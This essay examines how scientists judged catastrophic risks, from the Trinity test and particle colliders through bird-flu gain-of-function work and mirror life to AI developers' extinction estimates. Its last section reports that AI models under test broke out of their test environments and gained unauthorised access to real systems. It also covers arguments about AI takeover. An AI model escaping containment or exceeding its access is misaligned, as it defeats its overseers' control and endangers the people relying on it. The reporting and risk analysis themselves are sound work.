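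Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure. Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. If the report is accurate, Compton believed that a real risk of about three in a million was borderline acceptable.

With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Many people would accept it if the alternative was Hitler alone having the bomb, and a Nazi monopoly might well count as the supreme evil in Hans Jonas's exception. But Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity. The remaining case for the test rested on ending the war with Japan and on the American position after it. On an expected-value view that counts only people then alive, ending the war sooner might still have justified 7,000 expected deaths. The war with Japan is much harder to describe as the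 kind of threat Jonas had in mind.

A limit on risk is also useful only if someone can tell whether the risk is below it. The physicists had a strong argument that the air would not burn, but no way to derive from it a probability that Compton could compare with his limit.

### Joseph Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Liverpool, thought the Allies needed the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls becoming unhappy about the work but staying in case German scientists found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he resigned and returned to Britain.

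Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. By then most of his colleagues had the same information about Germany. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, writes that many of them, including Oppenheimer, still urged that the weapon be completed after Germany surrendered.

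Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because of the bomb's purpose rather than the risk that it might ignite the atmosphere. His case is still a good test of the replaceability argument, since many scientists had justified their work by saying that Germany would otherwise get the bomb first. Rotblat made his own work conditional on that justification and stopped when it no longer held.

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the bomb. It might have influenced other scientists, but he was not free to tell them why he was leaving. *Rotblat* (2009), an article on a blog about the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, reports that security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying. Employers who punish or silence people for leaving therefore make it harder for those who stay to reconsider.

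Other scientists objected without resigning. Nagamiya reports that in a July 1945 survey of 150 scientists at Compton's laboratory, about 40 percent opposed or had reservations about using the bomb against Japan. The physicist Leo Szilard and some 70 colleagues petitioned the president not to use it without warning, but Groves blocked the petition.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, or 6 megatons, but it released 15, according to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026). The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though the number is disputed. Ord puts the expected yield at 5 megatons, and press reports from the time, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*,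 put it at 4 to 6.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. A neutron striking lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, but fast neutrons break it up too, producing tritium and freeing another neutron. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

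The mistake was leaving out a reaction, so repeating the arithmetic would not have revealed it. Ord adds that American scientists had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about igniting the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. He takes the mistake as a warning against trusting the earlier result too much.

Bravo's designers were predicting the yield, so a missing source of energy made their answer wrong, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to show that even exaggerated energy gains could not exceed the losses, which left room for some mistakes. A margin of 1.6 would not have covered an error of Bravo's size, but that margin applied only at temperatures that the bombs could not produce in enough air. It is therefore reasonable to trust the ignition result more than the yield prediction, though neither calculation could allow for a process that nobody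 had thought of.

Hardly anyone would call the designers reckless about the lithium-7, because they did not know that it would react. Whether they were negligent depends on how easily they could have tested the assumption. But the planners could have prepared for a much larger explosion without foreseeing this particular mistake, because they knew that the design was new and that people lived downwind.

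### What the Moon can show about a collider

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a small lump of a hypothetical form of matter that would turn everything it touched into more of the same. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for this to destroy the Earth:

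1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Some lumps of it have a negative charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei.
3. RHIC's collisions can make such lumps.
4. A lump can survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter.
5. It then grows by fusing with nuclei, one after another, without stopping.

Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek wrote the safety paper that Brookhaven relied on, and Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz wrote a second. Both groups gave theoretical reasons to reject the first three conditions, and physicists generally find these reasons convincing. Both also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

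Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one of them should have destroyed the Moon by now. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk at RHIC. Dar and colleagues argued that dangerous strangelets from collisions in space would eventually fall into stars and blow them up, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

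The Moon argument can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the chance that RHIC makes a killer strangelet in its planned ten years, and suppose the Moon has undergone *N* times as many collisions of the relevant kind. The expected number of strangelets on the Moon is *N* × *p*, and the chance that the Moon has survived is

e^(−*N* × *p*)

If *N* × *p* were 10, the Moon would have had only a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving, so its existence is strong evidence against a risk that high. Its chance of surviving rises to 37 percent if *N* × *p* is 1, so its existence would not be surprising. The risk limits that Kent takes from the paper assume *N* × *p* = 1, which means *p* must be below about 1/*N*. A limit with 95 percent confidence would use *N* × *p* = 3, which allows a risk three times as high.

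The value of *N* depends on assumptions about how strangelets form and whether they survive. Collisions on the Moon throw their products forward at high speed, while collisions between two beams can leave them nearly at rest. A fast strangelet might break up before doing any damage. The physicists therefore gave several limits, and the table multiplies each by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Source of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Highest expected deaths |
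|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

These figures are ceilings. If the theoretical arguments are right, the true risk is zero.

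### Kent's criticism

Kent objected to what the physicists concluded from these numbers. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They also said that the result from Dar and colleagues, 1 in 50 million, was 100 million times below the value required for safety. Multiplying the two gives a safety threshold of two expected catastrophes in ten years. By that standard, RHIC would have counted as safe even if it was likely to destroy the Earth within five years.

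Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit was a risk of at most 1 in 50 million for each ten-year programme. Over 50 million such programmes, the chance of destroying the Earth could be as high as 63 percent.

None of these physicists thought such risks acceptable. In a 2015 note, Kent guesses that Busza and colleagues went wrong by taking too much reassurance from the Moon's survival. The Moon would almost certainly be gone if catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, but its survival is quite compatible with a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, which the argument also has to exclude.

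After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and said they considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Those arguments may well make a good case for RHIC, but the laboratory had publicised a different one. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly based on the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old paper.

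Kent also asked how small the risk ought to be. British policy on nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives

(5 × 0.000001) / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^-15

or one in a million billion per year. Future generations make the limit stricter still. By the same kind of calculation as Bostrom's, but with 10 billion people alive at a time instead of a billion, Kent counts 10^17 future lives, which lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year.

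De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit on the risk by the world's population. Kent did this to test whether the limit alone was good enough, which requires supposing that the risk is as high as the limit allows. The objection would be fair if he had been predicting 120 deaths. Kent thinks nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so this limit alone could not justify running it.

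That argument is more persuasive than his figure of 10^-15. As he partly concedes, the figure leaves out benefits, and it would rule out a machine that saved thousands of lives even if the expected harm were far smaller. A single safety report also could not establish so low a risk, because the chance of a flaw in the report would be far larger.

Some people involved in planning the colliders considered a looser standard, the "asteroid test". It permits an artificial risk of extinction if that risk is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

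### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which started in 2008, was built to reach much higher energies than earlier colliders. Under some speculative theories, it could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but critics asked what would happen if it did not.

CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), published safety reports in 2003 and 2008. The second estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth without destroying it. This argument left a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth. One made by two colliding beams might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

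Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this gap in 2008 by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. They assumed black holes do not evaporate and considered how quickly one might grow. If it grew slowly, it would need billions of years to damage the Earth, longer than the Sun will last. If it grew quickly, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago. Astronomers observe white dwarfs over a billion years old, which rules out quick growth.

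The LHC's safety case is better than the first one for RHIC, because the argument from the survival of white dwarfs would hold even if theorists were wrong about black holes evaporating. The two arguments are not wholly independent, since both depend on current physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg praised the LHC's safety work as thorough but warned that the theories behind it might all be inadequate. CERN also employed Mangano and most of the physicists who wrote the 2008 report. They published their reasoning so that other physicists could challenge it, which Compton's colleagues could not do during the war.

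### Judging one's own experiment

The legal scholar Eric Johnson argues that an agency is a poor judge of the risks of an experiment it wants to run. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he observes that American regulators often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy started RHIC even though one model allowed a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that it would make a dangerous strangelet. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 1 in 10,000 was the upper limit on a risk that was probably zero. But it shows that the department accepted a much weaker assurance about its own machine than regulators usually require of others.

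Johnson draws his reasons from economics and psychology. Agencies have interests of their own, scientists are less objective about their work than they think, and people in general misjudge very small chances. Politicians are unlikely to correct the mistake, because the idea of a collider destroying the Earth sounds like science fiction.

The physicists at RHIC had a strong reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would have killed them along with everyone else. But each of them would have been only one of six billion victims, while the discoveries, careers and prestige would have gone mostly to physicists. That reason is weaker still in Johnson's other example, NASA's launches of plutonium-powered spacecraft. Critics say an accident could spread enough plutonium to cause millions of cancers, and nearly all the victims would be people outside NASA.

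| Decision | Who decided | Main reason to think it safe | Limit on the risk | Who was in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago reactor | Compton | Power would rise slowly | None recorded | The university's president, and at first Groves and his committee |
| Trinity | Groves and the project's leaders | Hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it | Three in a million, if Buck is right | The public |
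| RHIC | The US government and Brookhaven | Theory and the survival of the Moon and stars | None agreed beforehand | Anyone who read only the first safety paper |
| LHC | CERN | Theory and the survival of dense stars | None agreed beforehand | No one, in principle |

Between 1942 and 2008, physicists became more open about the risk of catastrophe but no better at setting limits on it. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and including experts who have no stake in it. People who choose a limit after seeing the risk estimate can always choose one that the experiment meets, and by then they have usually built the machine. Johnson would also let courts review such decisions, although opponents' lawsuits against both colliders failed.

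### Why survival proves little

The world survived Trinity and both colliders, but that is weak evidence that the decisions were good. If the risk at Trinity was three in a million, the chance of survival was 99.9997 percent, and if the risk was 1 in 100, the chance was still 99 percent. Survival was almost equally likely either way, so it does little to show which figure is right.

Historians can study only the gambles with extinction that people survived, because if Trinity had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to examine the decision. Ordinary accidents leave evidence, so engineers could learn from Castle Bravo. The survival of the Moon and white dwarfs is also better evidence of safety than the Earth's survival, because astronomers could have found them destroyed.

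If Bethe was right, the atmosphere was never in danger. That does not excuse Compton if he believed that the risk was just under three in a million. A man who fires at a sleeping friend, believing that the gun may be loaded, can be blamed even if the gun was empty. The safe outcome of the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 therefore does not show that Compton was blameless. Whether he was to blame depends on what he believed about the danger and whether the war justified taking the risk.

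## Decisions in biological research

Unlike particle physicists, who had no record of accidents from which to estimate the danger of a collider, biologists have records of laboratory workers infecting themselves with the microbes they study. Even so, two published estimates of the risk from the same kind of flu experiment differ by a factor of about 40 million.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Berg had already put off an experiment of his own. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with a few lawyers and journalists, and agreed to resume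 most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. They continued to postpone the most hazardous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this basis in 1976. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them with rules for all biohazards.

The harms that Berg's group feared have not appeared. That is better evidence of safety than the world's survival of the Trinity test, because laboratories have repeated recombinant DNA experiments a great many times. But nobody had this evidence in 1975, and most of the people who voted to resume the work were biologists who stood to gain from it.

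### Bird flu in ferrets

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams altered it so that it could spread between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The teams wanted to identify warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the NIH funded both studies.

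Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that an American advisory board on biosecurity then recommended against publishing either team's paper. The board feared that somebody could use the details to make a weapon. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that flu researchers agreed in early 2012 to a 60-day pause, but it lasted more than eight months. Both papers came out that year.

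By the time the board read the papers, the two laboratories had already made the viruses, and they and their funder had exposed everyone else to whatever risk of an accident there was. The board could advise only on who should learn the teams' methods.

### An estimate from past accidents

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used past infections to estimate the risk of a laboratory accident. American high-containment laboratories reported four infections in a period covering 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. This rate is a minimum, because the 2,044 includes laboratories at other levels of containment. In models of how flu spreads, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

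| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.6 million |

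The last two rows correct a small arithmetic error in the article, which gave 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in a pandemic and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. A second set of records, from NIH's own laboratories, showed about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year, which suggests a higher risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. The result could be too high, because flu laboratories take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

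### Fouchier's reply

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier used the same American accident reports to calculate that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He pointed out that none of the four reported infections involved a virus, and he lowered his estimate of the risk for each of his laboratory's precautions.

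His result is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows how much of the gap comes from each of his assumptions and lists the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's assumption | Reduction in risk | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, and the rate is per worker | 14 times | He leaves out bacterial infections but keeps the laboratories that study bacteria |
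| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs make his laboratory safer | 10 times | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccination protects workers | 3 times | Many workers in the accident records had vaccines too |
| Antiviral drugs protect exposed workers | 5 times | Many workers in the records also had prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 times | 5 to 8 times is more likely |
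| Quarantine keeps exposed workers away from others | 100 times | No data support the figure, and it assumes that someone notices the exposure |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |

The first row also contains a statistical mistake. If nobody has seen an event in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That is only slightly lower than the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace.

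A bigger problem is that several of his precautions can fail together. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cuts the chance of spread by a factor of about 9 rather than 100, and the workers who are not quarantined will not have been given the drugs either. Precautions inside the laboratory are also useless once the virus has left it by mistake. In three American incidents that became public in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless.

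Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments shows why a figure like Fouchier's 33 billion years offers little reassurance. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that Fouchier is right, and that if he is wrong, the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is correct. The chance of a pandemic is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, with 17 expected deaths, and nearly all of this risk comes from the 1 percent chance that he is wrong.

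Fouchier is surely right that a well-run laboratory is safer than the average one, and the high estimate of 1.6 million deaths requires the worst value for almost every input. NIH later paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a separate assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises the result as a yearly chance of between 0.002 and 0.1 percent, for the whole United States, that an accident in this kind of research would cause a pandemic. The top of that range equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's high estimate for a single laboratory. Even the bottom is far above Fouchier's figure, although his covers only one laboratory.

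### What the experiments were worth

Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Kent rejected a similar comparison between colliders and asteroids, arguing that natural deaths do not excuse additional ones. But flu research, unlike a collider, is supposed to reduce the natural danger.

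The natural chance of a pandemic is about 3.3 percent a year, and by Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, each year of work in one laboratory adds 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. If natural and laboratory-caused pandemics are equally deadly, that year of work would have to prevent between 0.3 and 3 percent of the deaths expected from one year of natural risk to offset this added risk. Research that improved vaccines or early warning might do that.

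The benefits of the ferret experiments are uncertain. American health officials reported using the results to judge which wild viruses were most threatening, and sent teams to Cambodia partly on that basis. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether the viruses identified this way were more dangerous. Fouchier doubted that his viruses would spread well in people, which also weakens his case for the benefits, because results that do not apply to humans cannot give much warning of a human pandemic.

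Experiments with potential pandemic pathogens should be compared with other ways to spend the same money. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the Nuremberg Code, a 1947 statement of research ethics. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger life only if safer methods cannot provide the same benefits. This argument is persuasive because it does not require an exact estimate of the risk. To answer it, Fouchier would have to show that the ferret experiments had taught something important that safer research could not.

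### American policy since 2014

In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Such work is usually called "gain-of-function" research, though the term also covers much harmless work. The government commissioned a risk assessment before deciding what to allow. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on that assessment at Gryphon, describe in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) how the process ended with new White House guidance. In December 2017, NIH lifted the pause and added an extra review before funding such projects, according to *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A May 2024 policy combined the rules on dangerous pathogens with those on research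 that others could misuse.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 overrode the 2024 policy. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to its *Implementation Update*. The following month, NIH ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Staff at its infectious disease institute had listed projects that might qualify and removed those they considered outside the definition. NIH's leadership ordered them to submit the full list, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

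On 20 July 2026, the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban.

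The policy gives specific people duties that earlier reviewers could leave to one another. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a project might be dangerous, and a named official at the institution must certify the application under penalty of law. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare safe. After a false declaration, a researcher or institution can lose federal funding for up to five years. Thompson's proposal for named overseers had much the same purpose. But the independent body only makes recommendations, so the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the final decision.

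The policy also does not give a number for its probability threshold. It lets researchers disregard an outcome that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", regardless of how many people that outcome might kill. Parfit's point about the nuclear engineer applies here, so a small chance of killing a billion people should not be treated the same as an equally small chance of overloading the hospitals.

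Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research could be either too lax or too strict, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same reporters that the rules would discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects still on hold concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training.

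The ban covers only federal funding, though officials are considering rules for private research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice issued in July 2026, keeps the suspended projects on hold until agencies have published detailed guidance and set up the independent body. The deadline for the guidance was 17 November 2026, though another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027.

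### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Nobody has made one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. If so, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

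In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science*, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes. Some of them had worked towards mirror life, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her attempt to build a mirror cell. The group thought that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

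Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title. Scientists find it harder to agree on where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may make good medicines, but the methods for making them could also help researchers make a mirror cell.

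The American policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms in its funding ban. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against the research by that September, and some scientists opposed a ban at that stage. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could help enforce a ban, but it might come too late to contain an organism that had escaped.

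### Continuing and giving up

The flu researchers could not agree on the risk even with accident records. The mirror-life scientists stopped their work without such records, and they could not have measured the danger directly without making the organism. Stopping was reasonable because they could describe a plausible way for mirror bacteria to kill a very large number of people, and most of the hoped-for medical benefits require only mirror molecules. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would mean 800,000 expected deaths, and no known use of a whole mirror cell has benefits close to large enough to justify that.

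Giving up was also easier for the mirror-cell researchers, whose goal was still distant, than for Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had finished experiments, funded laboratories and results to defend. Fouchier's estimate is not necessarily wrong, but he chose several of its uncertain numbers himself, and his choices favoured his own research. Adamala's judgement is more credible because it went against her own project, though she could still be mistaken.

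The mirror-life scientists published their reasons for stopping, whereas Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. Publishing weakens the replaceability argument, because researchers who explain publicly why they stopped may persuade possible successors and their funders to stay out as well. It also creates a risk, because people who want to do harm can learn from it what to try to make.

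Scientists who decide not to make a mirror cell, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells, bind only themselves. One laboratory that thinks the danger is exaggerated could still make one even if all the others refrain, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. An agreement not to make mirror cells is easiest to reach while they are still years away and few scientists have built careers on making them.

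## Decisions in artificial intelligence companies

The mirror-cell researchers stopped because they could describe a way for their work to kill a very large number of people. Many developers of advanced AI say the same about their own work but have continued. The risks they describe are also much larger than the limit Compton reportedly set for the chance of igniting the atmosphere, which was three in a million. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

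### What developers say about the risk

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, but Häggström notes that Amodei put the existential risk from AI at 10 to 25 percent in an interview that year. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, so this figure is not strictly comparable with later ones.

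Other insiders gave estimates of the risk in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, put it at more than 10 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. His *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

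| Who | When | Estimate | Expected deaths, if all 8 billion people would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2023 | 10 to 25% | 800 million to 2 billion |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% within ten years | More than 800 million |
| Irving | October 2026 | About 50% | 4 billion |
| Turner | October 2026 | 1 in 3 within ten years | 2.7 billion |

These numbers are expressions of personal confidence rather than the results of a calculation. Irving does not claim that the 50 percent figure is precise and uses it to show that basic disputes about AI remain open. People who are alarmed are also more likely to publish an estimate, so the table is weak evidence of what the typical developer believes. But even if Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the risk would be 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the risk of the test run.

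Compton's colleagues had a strong argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable argument that superintelligence would be safe. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

The estimates cover AI from every developer, so they don't show how much risk Anthropic or OpenAI adds by developing AI, which is the figure that matters most for judging either company.

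### Developers who think the danger is negligible

Some people in the industry reject these estimates. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". One of them is a vice president at Google. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mines, power plants, factories and shipping all ran automatically, and each step toward this would give people a chance to intervene. They suspect that most AI researchers keep working because those researchers also think extinction is a remote possibility.

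The journalist Carl Franzen is also unworried. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. He adds that if one did attack, people could fight back with other AI systems of similar power. He is more afraid of people using AI to hurt one another.

The claim that intelligence brings good values is the weaker of these arguments. Häggström cites the opposing view that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. The argument about chances to intervene is better, but those chances help only if somebody takes them. Many people at the leading companies say competition keeps them from slowing down alone.

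What a developer can be blamed for depends partly on what they believe about the risk. On the usual view, someone who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible is not reckless, though they may still be negligent. A developer who puts the risk at 10 percent cannot plead ignorance and has to show that the risk is justified. The developer who dismisses the risk puts other people in the same danger and, by not warning them, gives them less chance to object. It may therefore seem unfair that the candid developer is the one exposed to the graver charge of recklessness.

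Dismissing the danger also takes a great deal of confidence. Suppose a sceptical engineer thinks there is only a 1-in-20 chance that Hubinger is right, and otherwise no risk at all. The engineer's own estimate should then be

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or half a percent, which amounts to 40 million expected deaths. To bring the risk down to the test run's one in a million, the engineer would have to put the chance that Hubinger is right at 1 in 100,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a technology that does not yet exist, when well-informed colleagues disagree.

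### From the July letter to the September resignation

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,300.

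Employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, so that the option would exist. This request was more limited than the call to slow down described in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that companies should start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

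That summer, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. Nolan adds that both took steps to pause training during their investigations. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pauses show that the companies could interrupt their work for a specific reason, but not that they had slowed down overall.

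Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In his view, OpenAI's staff did not fully grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to win the race. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

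Unlike Rotblat, Coxon was free to explain himself, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. An employee who publicly explains a resignation gives outsiders information they could not easily get otherwise, which may do more good than withholding one person's labour.

Two senior Anthropic researchers then publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Hubinger said that Coxon was right about the danger and gave his own estimate, but added that Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned. He also wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

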